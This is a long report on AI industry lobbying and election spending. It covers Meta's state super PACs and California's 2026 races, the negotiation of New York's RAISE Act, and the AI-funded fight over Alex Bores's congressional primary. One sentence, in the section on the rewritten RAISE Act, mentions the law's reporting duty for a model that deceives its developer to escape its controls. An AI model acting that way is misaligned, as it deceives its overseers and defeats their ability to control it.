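San Francisco Public Press attributed the late cuts largely to industry lobbying, and in a later article it cited a Rolling Stone report that technology lobbyists had descended on the Capitol in the final weeks. The timing supports this explanation, and most of the cuts reduced the burden on the companies. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and his office took part in the talks. Wiener needed his signature and may have accepted some of the cuts to secure it. Even then, companies could have lobbied Newsom's office for the same cuts.

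## Meta's position on state AI bills and its political spending in California

Meta said very little publicly about SB 53 while the legislature was debating it. That same summer, it began putting tens of millions of dollars into committees that help elect state politicians who share its view of AI regulation.

### SB 53 and the EU Code

One of Meta's trade associations opposed SB 53, but Meta took no formal position and praised the law only after Newsom signed it. Meta may have come to favor the bill slightly earlier. AllMind AI's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an automated summary of a news article written while Newsom was still deciding, lists Meta and Anthropic as supporters. This is weak evidence, and the summary may well have misreported a polite remark as support. Anthropic in effect asked Newsom to sign the bill, but Meta is not known to have done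 so.

It would make sense for Meta to view SB 53 more favorably than SB 1047. In 2024 it objected mainly to being held responsible for modified copies of its open models, and SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophes.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed that signing the EU Code of Practice or a CAISI agreement should count as compliance in California. Meta had less to gain from this than OpenAI because it had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so it would have needed a federal agreement. Its refusal also made it harder for Meta to use OpenAI's main argument, that California was asking companies to repeat work they had already promised to do in Europe.

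### The case against state AI laws

Meta's public argument in 2025 was about state laws in general. Quartz reported that when the company launched its national committee in September, Brian Rice, its vice-president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened American innovation and investment. In August, Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* quoted the company's warning that Sacramento's approach "could stifle innovation, block AI progress".

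Meta told CIO Dive that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. That number is a poor measure of the burden on a company like Meta, because many bills never become law and "AI-related" covers far more than the training of frontier models. It is better evidence that states might eventually pass conflicting rules. California alone was considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI by early 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

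OpenAI had used the patchwork argument to call for Washington to regulate frontier models. Rice used it to justify Meta's involvement in state elections, saying that state lawmakers were "uniquely positioned" to keep the United States ahead in technology. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) gave a practical reason for this: Congress looked unlikely to pass much technology regulation soon, which left state legislatures as the companies' biggest problem. Capital & Main (2026) suggested that, with the federal moratorium on state AI laws defeated, the companies may well see state legislation as their path to lighter regulation.

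### The committees

In July 2025 Meta transferred $20 million to a new California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which can spend only on state politics. According to *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (Çelebi, 2025), Rice would lead the committee, and it would support candidates critical of laws like SB 53.

Çelebi's article, which relies on a Politico report, appeared on 27 August, two days before the Appropriations Committee removed the audits from SB 53. A candidate who criticised the bill that week was therefore criticising a stricter version than the one Meta later praised. Still, Meta's $20 million in political spending suggests that it wanted to change the direction of California's AI laws.

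Meta was the committee's only announced backer. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, contrasted the committee with a more traditional super PAC announced the same day, to which several large industry donors planned to give over $100 million in total. A single donor does not have to agree with others about which candidates to support. Meta later funded another California committee alongside Google, which fits badly with the idea that Meta wanted to hurt its AI rivals.

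Meta announced its national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, on 23 September, six days before Newsom signed SB 53. Axios reported that Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would run it and that it would support state candidates from both parties. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into the two committees, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). If the California committee had received only its first $20 million by then, the national one had received about $45 million.

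Meta and Google jointly fund California Leads, a committee that concentrates on the state legislature. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described the committee alongside Meta's own super PACs in Texas and California. Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party in August 2025, and contributed to 20 incumbents from both parties.

### The 2026 races

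California held its primary on 2 June 2026 and its general election on 3 November. All candidates for a legislative seat run in the same primary, and the top two advance regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other in both elections.

Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the legislative races, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive, union-backed ones. At least nine of the Democrats they backed won seats. California Leads spent $17 million. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Together they made 30 per cent of all independent spending on the races, so California Leads' share was about an eighth.

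The table gives the races for which the reporting names candidates and results. It includes one race without Meta's money, for comparison.

| Race | Outside money | Meta's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly District 67, Orange and Los Angeles counties | $9.2 million for Mark Pulido and against Ada Briceño | One of four main funders, with Google, Airbnb and Larsen | Pulido won |
| Senate District 10, Silicon Valley | $3.41 million for Scott Sakakihara in the primary, from tech committees and investors | Not separately known | Sakakihara won |
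| Assembly seat in Fresno | Support for Annalisa Perea | A Meta-funded committee backed her | Perea won |
| Re-election of Senator Tony Strickland, Republican | Support from California Leads | Joint funder | Strickland lost |
| Re-election of Assemblymember Greg Wallis, Republican | Support from California Leads | Joint funder | Wallis lost |
| Senate seat in San Diego | Support from California Leads for Ed Musgrove, Republican | Joint funder | Musgrove lost |
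| Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco | Nearly $4 million against Jackie Elward's interests, for another Democrat | None | Elward won |

*Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026), a Fresno edition of the same report, is the source for Perea's support. The figures for Sakakihara and the three Republican defeats come from a San Jose edition, *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*. The $3.41 million figure originally comes from a website that campaigns against technology money, so it deserves a little caution.

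The race between Pulido and Briceño is the clearest case in which money might have changed the result. Briceño, a labour leader, had the endorsement of the California Democratic Party, and her own polling in April put her well ahead of Pulido, a city councilmember in Cerritos. The $9.2 million arrived between 9 April and the primary. Two local card rooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. She said Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". She may be right, but losing candidates have a reason to blame money, and a campaign's private polls can be wrong.

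Smith (2026), in the opinion column *Tech Bet Big on California*, called Big Tech a clear loser of the primary. The column focused on the industry's statewide ambitions and came out two days after the vote, while officials were still counting ballots. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, by the Phoenix Project, which is hostile to technology money, counted California Leads and Grow California among the winners. The Phoenix Project was looking at smaller races, where it thought $1 million went much further than in a campaign for governor. The November results support its view of the legislative races.

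California's campaign finance regulator publishes the top donors to committees that have raised at least $1 million for a single candidate or ballot measure (FPPC, 2026). The list shows that Meta's California committee gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to the same campaign. Because the list leaves out committees that support many candidates at once, it misses most of what Meta's committee and California Leads spent directly.

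### What election money can do that a letter cannot

A company that writes to a legislature has to say what it wants, usually about one bill, and its critics can read the letter and respond. Wiener publicly answered Meta's 2024 letter on SB 1047 within days. Election spending lets a company influence who will vote on hundreds of later bills, including ones not yet written, without taking a position on any of them.

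The spending can also affect politicians who never receive any of the money. After Pulido's race, any Democrat in a safe seat knows that a few companies can bring $9 million into a local primary in under two months. A legislator might reasonably hesitate to sponsor a bill those companies dislike. No filing would record a decision not to sponsor one, so outsiders have no good way of knowing how often this happens.

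According to Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, the law also limits a person to giving a legislative candidate $5,900 per election but does not cap independent spending, as long as the spender does not coordinate advertising with the candidate's campaign. California Leads gave $100,000 to an independent committee supporting David Penaloza in Assembly District 68, about 17 times the limit on direct contributions from a person.

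Johnson and Kimelman reported that Meta spent a record sum on lobbying in 2025, when technology companies were trying to soften AI regulation and shape half a dozen bills on data centres. Election spending probably makes lobbying more effective, because legislators are more likely to listen to a company that supported their election or whose support they want next time.

### What the wins prove

A win for a candidate Meta supported does not show that Meta stopped a bill, and often does not show that its money won the seat. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cited political analysts who said technology groups won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. There, the groups mainly influenced which Democrat won. In races between the parties, Strickland, Wallis and Musgrove lost despite California Leads' spending, in a good year for Democrats.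 Elward, a union-backed candidate, beat a better-funded opponent.

The voters who elected these candidates weren't necessarily voting for lighter AI regulation, either. The committee that supported Penaloza, with California Leads' help, called itself "Focused on Affordability" and promised lower prices. The Phoenix Project says technology-backed groups in Los Angeles hid their connection to the industry and chose candidates with deep local roots. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs in Texas ran ads that did not mention AI, although the most prolific of them was not Meta's. These groups presumably avoid the subject because it would move few voters and put off some.

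Money can also pass through groups whose aims differ from the donor's. Meta is one of the two top donors to the California Medical Association's independent spending committee, which gave $75,000 to the committee supporting Penaloza and $100,000 to a committee supporting Sara Deen in Assembly District 66. The state's largest teachers' union gave $300,000 to the committee supporting Deen, so her case would be poor evidence of a plan to weaken AI laws. Meta also has reasons to care about the legislature that are unrelated to frontier models, such as data centres.

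Even if all nine winners opposed AI regulation, they could not have stopped SB 53, which passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and needed only 41 votes. SB 1047 passed with 49, so losing nine would have left it one vote short. On these numbers, new members matter most for strict bills and at the committee stage, where legislators removed SB 53's audits before the full Assembly voted. This calculation is hypothetical, because the winners are not all in the Assembly and some may support such bills.

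### Meta's explanation and its critics

Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that the national committee was meant to fend off badly written state technology bills. The industry also argues that technology companies advocate for themselves like any other interest group. Unions do spend heavily in the same races. In Penaloza's district, the committee supporting his opponent, Jessie Lopez, raised $2.46 million, mostly from unions, while the one supporting him raised $1.15 million. But the money in the Briceño race was far from balanced, and few interest groups can put $65 million into state politics in well under a year.

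Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, which campaigns for open government, told Piedmont Exedra that companies would pour money into AI policy because California's rules were still at an early stage. His explanation is more convincing than critics' accusation that the companies are trying to buy votes in the legislature, because it doesn't depend on secret bargains. Meta can support people who already agree with it before the legislature has settled the rules. Meta describes its committees in a similar way, but claims that the results would be good for everyone else too.

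Meta's election spending gives no sign that its position softened in 2026. In February Meta still said it was spending because of a flood of burdensome state AI bills, as it had the previous autumn, and it kept funding California races through to November. After the results, Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, said the group was not "taking our foot off the gas for 2028".

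## New York's RAISE Act, from June to December 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter, and Governor Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with SB 53's text. Anthropic criticised the June bill and welcomed the replacement. OpenAI took no known public position until the signing, when it also expressed approval. Trade associations and a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did most of the public campaigning for a veto.

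### The June text

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work for the data company Palantir, sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said he had sent the leading AI companies a draft in autumn 2024 and a second that December. He said some groups responded with "very substantive engagement", but venture capital firms in California chose not to comment on the text and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

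The New York State Senate text barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 contained a similar ban, but SB 53 does not.

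In the bill, "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers, with exceptions for training and testing. A company might therefore have been barred from using a new model internally if it was too dangerous to sell. The company would judge the risk first, and the attorney general could go to court if that judgement looked wrong. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

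### Jack Clark's criticisms and Alex Bores's answers

The day after the vote, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Anthropic had no official position and that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to a request for comment. Clark made four criticisms, and Bores replied publicly that Anthropic's usual urgency about these dangers seemed "surprisingly absent".

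Clark thought some key definitions were so broad or unclear that companies would not know how to comply. Bores's reply focused on the other points, and Clark was largely right about this one. The bill required companies to have "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and defined neither phrase. But many laws rely on courts to decide what is reasonable, and in 2024 Anthropic had been content for a court to judge a company's care after a catastrophe. The June bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for that judgement before a catastrophe happened.

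Clark also objected that the state might act against a faulty safety plan before the company had a chance to correct it. The bill gave companies no such chance. Bores replied that only the attorney general could enforce the law, and that a right to correct faults first would make it "effectively toothless". This is a good answer for serious breaches, because such a right would let a company ignore the law until somebody noticed and then comply without penalty, but it is a weaker answer for clerical mistakes. A grace period limited to minor violations, like the one SB 53 briefly contained that summer, would have met most of Clark's concern.

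Clark complained that the bill combined an extremely broad definition of reportable incidents with a very short deadline of 72 hours. He feared that companies would report too much and be distracted from the big problems. Apart from actual critical harm, the bill listed events such as theft of a model's weights, the critical failure of a safety control, unauthorised use, and a model acting other than at a user's request. The list was very broad, but an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A customer sharing a password, for example, would be unauthorised use but would not meet that test. Other cases would be harder to judge because the bill did not say how large the increase had to be.

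Bores answered that the financial industry already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours and that the bill required only a short first report. The bill's text supports him, since a company had to give the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Companies would probably have reported some trivial events to be safe, but this would have been little work for businesses of their size.

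Clark's last criticism was that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores called this scaremongering. The maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation applied to every duty in the bill, including paperwork. But the bill tied the amount to the severity of the violation, so a large fine for a late document would have been hard to defend in court.

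He was clearly right about smaller companies, because the bill applied only above $100 million in training costs. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that very few start-ups have budgets of that size, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. A company with little revenue could still have been covered. Transformer suggested Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, though it is hardly a small business in the usual sense. Clark's claim about smaller companies was his least defensible, because Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and must have known the threshold.

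None of Clark's four criticisms was about the ban on releasing dangerous models, the bill's most demanding provision. He did write that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency", and a ban goes beyond transparency. Anthropic may have disliked the ban but not wanted to argue publicly that companies should be free to release such models.

### The campaign for a veto

The AI Alliance, which had also opposed SB 1047, wrote to the leaders of both houses two days before the vote. AI Alliance (2025) called the duties "unworkable" and the bill a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It argued that developers cannot control what others do with open models and would be liable for harm they could not prevent.

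The claim about liability is wrong. Under the June text, harm caused by somebody else counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and different safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. The Alliance had a better point about releases. The bill required companies to test whether somebody could modify a model in a way that made critical harm more likely, and nobody can recall published weights. A developer that found such a danger would have had to keep the weights private, which would have been a real restriction, but only on models with a serious risk.

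The group also argued that the bill's computing threshold was a bad measure of danger because smaller models were catching up with large ones. The bill partly dealt with this by covering some models made by knowledge distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

After the vote, the bill's opponents turned to lobbying the governor for a veto. The Chamber of Progress said the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also asked for a veto, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. NetChoice, another technology trade association, joined them. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the industry was also lobbying against two other bills, one on health data and one on warnings for "addictive" online features.

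Some opponents predicted that developers would stop offering their best models in New York. Bores told Zeff he was "very confident" that developers had no economic reason to do so. New York has the third-largest state economy, and a company could have avoided the bill only by keeping its model out of the state entirely.

Much of the visible spending came from the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The table combines figures from Transformer and *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

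| Group | What it paid for | Amount | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Contracts with lobbying firms in 2025 | Over $250,000 | Not applicable |
| American Innovators Network | Google ads against the RAISE Act, from late June | Almost $60,000 | Shown over 6 million times |
| American Innovators Network | Facebook ads, June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Shown about 2 million times |
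| AI Alliance | Ads on Meta's platforms, from 23 November | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Possibly over 2 million people |

The lobbying contracts covered AI regulation in New York generally, so only part of that money was spent on the RAISE Act. The Google and Facebook ads also reached fewer people than it appears, because one person may see the same ad many times. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", including petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network also sent New Yorkers text messages. Gounardes and Bores said opponents had spent "millions" to kill or weaken the bill. The sums in the table total less than half a million dollars, but they exclude lobbying by individual companies and spending by the super PAC attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

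The AI Alliance ads warned that the bill would "stifle job growth". The group's members include New York University and Cornell as well as Meta and IBM. Field asked several of the universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none answered before publication. It would be a mistake to count any of them as opponents. The case for counting Meta is stronger, because it co-founded the Alliance and had made the same argument about open models in its own letter on SB 1047.

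Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also lobbied in New York. Both concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Neither company publicly said what it wanted changed. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July, the month after Clark's criticisms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

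Elon Musk's xAI took no known position on the RAISE Act. The American Prospect reported in 2026 that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, listed the act as a business risk in its corporate filings. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of opposition.

San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators supported the bill, and that 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it in a poll. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it unchanged. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), a statement of 31 July, the sponsors quoted a warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI's growing ability to create biological threats.

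### The governor's rewrite

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after passing it, according to Open States. Hochul sent her proposed chapter amendment the same day. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the amendment crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources described the governor's message as "take it or leave it".

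Hochul did change her position, though, and signed the bill ten days later. The table compares the June bill with her first offer, as Lapowsky and Dayen described it, and with the bill the sponsors introduced in January to carry out the agreement, as published by the New York State Legislature.

| Subject | June bill | Hochul's first offer | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the first offer |
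| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
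| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some coverage mixed up the last two columns. Field and Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* both described the longer reporting deadline as part of Hochul's rewrite, but it was dropped during the negotiations.

Removing the ban on risky releases changed the bill most. Under the agreed version, a company must publish its tests and follow its own safety framework, but if that framework allows a risky release, the state cannot object on safety grounds. The revenue test also lets a well-funded company with little revenue avoid the main duties. The sponsors had included the distillation rule partly to reach foreign companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models by distillation.

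San Francisco Public Press argued, mostly correctly, that the new definition of an incident turned an early warning system into a record of disasters. The June bill could have required a company to report stolen model weights as soon as the theft made critical harm more likely. The agreed version requires a report only once somebody has been killed or injured. Gounardes's spokesman said the senator had written the original rule to close this loophole in California's law. Companies must still give early warning if a model deceives them in order to escape its controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

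The sponsors also won several provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and must report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules and publish a yearly report. Developers will pay for the office and must file statements with it naming their main owners. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

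OpenAI asked that federal commitments count as compliance. New York, like California, may accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. Unlike California, it also requires companies using this option to send the state copies of whatever they report to the federal government, so New York would keep receiving the information even if it no longer set the standard.

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country" in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). It is stronger than SB 53 on reporting deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, as did the June bill. The practical gain for New Yorkers is fairly small, because California's law already required the same companies to publish most of this material. The main difference is that, once the New York law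 takes effect, the state's own attorney general will also be able to punish them if they fail to publish it.

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She did not sign the amendments until 27 March, so the original bill, with its ban, seems to have been in force for about a week.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave statements to the *New York Times* when Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. According to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company still preferred a single federal standard, but that "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State" was a big step in the right direction. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, welcomed the fact that two of the largest states had now "enacted AI transparency legislation", according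 to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She also called for a federal law.

The bill before Hochul was the June version, but the companies were almost certainly praising the agreed replacement. Both welcomed New York's similarity to California, and the June bill resembled SB 53 much less than the replacement did. Heck's description also fits a law about disclosure better than one that bans dangerous releases. Neither company is known to have publicly asked Hochul to sign the June version, so neither should count as a supporter of it. Both companies made their statements when the outcome was settled, so they risked nothing by making them.

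Anthropic thus backed a law that kept the 72-hour deadline Clark had criticised. It had asked for 15 days in SB 1047 in 2024, and Hochul's first offer also allowed 15 days. The reversal was smaller than it looks, because Clark had objected to a short deadline combined with a broad definition, and the agreed version narrowed the definition so much that companies should rarely have anything to report. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent and exempted companies with modest revenue from them. It met three of Clark's four requests, but did not give companies a chance to correct a fault before the attorney general acts. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53, so rejecting a close copy of it would have been odd.

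Other opponents also came to support the law. Tech:NYC, the New York technology industry's lobbying group, had wanted the bill to be more like SB 53 and called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). CNBC reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC opposing Bores, now supported the final law.

### How far companies influenced the rewrite

Axios reported that technology and AI lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks, naming Andreessen Horowitz. He also confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. In August, Lehane had said publicly that he hoped other states would copy an agreement between California and the AI companies. New York's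 decision to copy SB 53 partly fits that hope, but this does not show that OpenAI caused it.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for her re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted one in October that raised nearly $250,000, partly from AI experts. Because the donors wanted opposite things, their donations are poor evidence that either group bought the result.

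The more serious accusations against Hochul come from unnamed sources. One told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her", but offered no evidence beyond the timing. The super PAC, Leading the Future, had released an advertisement against Bores that week, more than six months before the primary, so Hochul may have been part of the intended audience. Others told Dayen that she had delayed the bill to raise as much money as possible from both sides. Her spokeswoman denied that donations affected government decisions and said Hochul judged legislation on its merits.

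Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the June bill was not specific enough. The bill's vague wording gives this some support, but it doesn't explain removing the distillation rule or cutting the fines, which were already specific. A wish to match California's law explains those changes better. President Trump was also about to order federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and a law that matched California's would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws.

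No public document shows a frontier developer asking Hochul for a particular change, and New York does not publish the negotiations over chapter amendments. According to Lapowsky's unnamed sources, Tech:NYC had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but Hochul's offer left that wording out, which counts against the idea that lobbyists dictated the text. Her office probably turned to SB 53 because another Democratic governor had already signed it and the largest companies had said they could accept it.

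## Campaign money and Alex Bores's race for Congress

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Groups connected with the AI industry spent about $27 million supporting or attacking him in the Democratic primary on 23 June, which he lost to another Assemblymember, Micah Lasher. Most of the money came from executives, investors and advocacy groups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have paid for any advertisements about Bores, although news reports often described the race as a contest between the two companies.

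### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs with an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. It launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties.

Almost all the network's early money came from four people. It raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $12.5 million each, according to federal records cited by Gizmodo.

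On 17 November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Leading the Future accepted the milder RAISE Act that Governor Hochul and the sponsors agreed on a month later, but kept spending against Bores.

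A reasonable explanation for this is that Bores would help write federal law in Congress, and the bill he first passed is a better guide to what he would want there than the one he had to settle for. But Leading the Future probably also meant to warn other politicians. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that had asked Hochul for a veto. He said super PACs in the AI debate are partly "sending a signal to other politicians", and that Leading the Future was signaling that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

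### Public First Action

The main group on Bores's side was Public First Action, a nonprofit led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. It works with both parties and has affiliated super PACs. It wants AI companies to be more open about their models and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

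Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Carson objected to the idea that his group was an Anthropic tool. He told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its organisers attributed the fundraising to a backlash against the AI industry's super PACs.

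Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor and one of Grow California's main funders, separately pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation", which equates Leading the Future with OpenAI.

### What the groups spent and what they said

Three days after the vote, Rogelberg put the total at $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Other totals differ, mostly because they count different groups. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg count from July that found over $29 million for the two sides combined. The Intercept counted only the Leading the Future and Public First networks and found $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That was 42 per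 cent of the two networks' spending on primaries nationwide. The difference between the totals is probably money from Larsen and other independent donors.

On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin. He had complained early in the race about the money against him, and for a while he was clearly the underdog. Brown and colleagues reported that by June his supporters had spent more than $10 million, not counting Larsen's pledge, while Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million.

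Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme and portrayed him as bought by Anthropic. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, said Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. His rivals took up the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy family member who was also running, told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between two ideologies rather than two companies. The Verge Today reported that his campaign had never planned to make AI safety its main theme, and that the super PACs had forced the label on him.

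Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Schlossberg came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. According to an article reposted by Encode AI, the former White House adviser Dean Ball suggested that Lasher's support for a moratorium could make him worse for the industry than Bores, who does not support one.

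### Whether Brockman's money speaks for OpenAI

Three weeks before the primary, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never given to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. It said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and wrote in bold, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views."

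Critics think the June statement leaves out too much. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called Leading the Future the "brainchild" of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and noted that the Brockmans had supplied about a third of its money. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the network. It also reported that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help run it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI replied that Lehane "was consulted" in 2025 and had no current involvement. The June statement may well have been accurate about June, but it did not mention that OpenAI's top political strategist had helped at the start.

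Transformer also had text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. He wrote in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either. Leamer was most likely describing Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, as OpenAI's. If so, his messages show that someone running part of the operation saw no real difference between OpenAI and its president, but they don't prove that the company paid.

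OpenAI's record on the RAISE Act suggests that Leading the Future was not carrying out the company's policy. Lehane praised the law when Hochul signed it, and in 2026 OpenAI named it as a possible model for federal legislation, but Leading the Future spent $8 million attacking Bores, the law's sponsor. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act too, while still opposing Bores. Transformer noticed that the group's messages on state laws were moving in the same direction as OpenAI's. OpenAI may have influenced the group, or the group may simply have seen that the milder law was popular and already settled.

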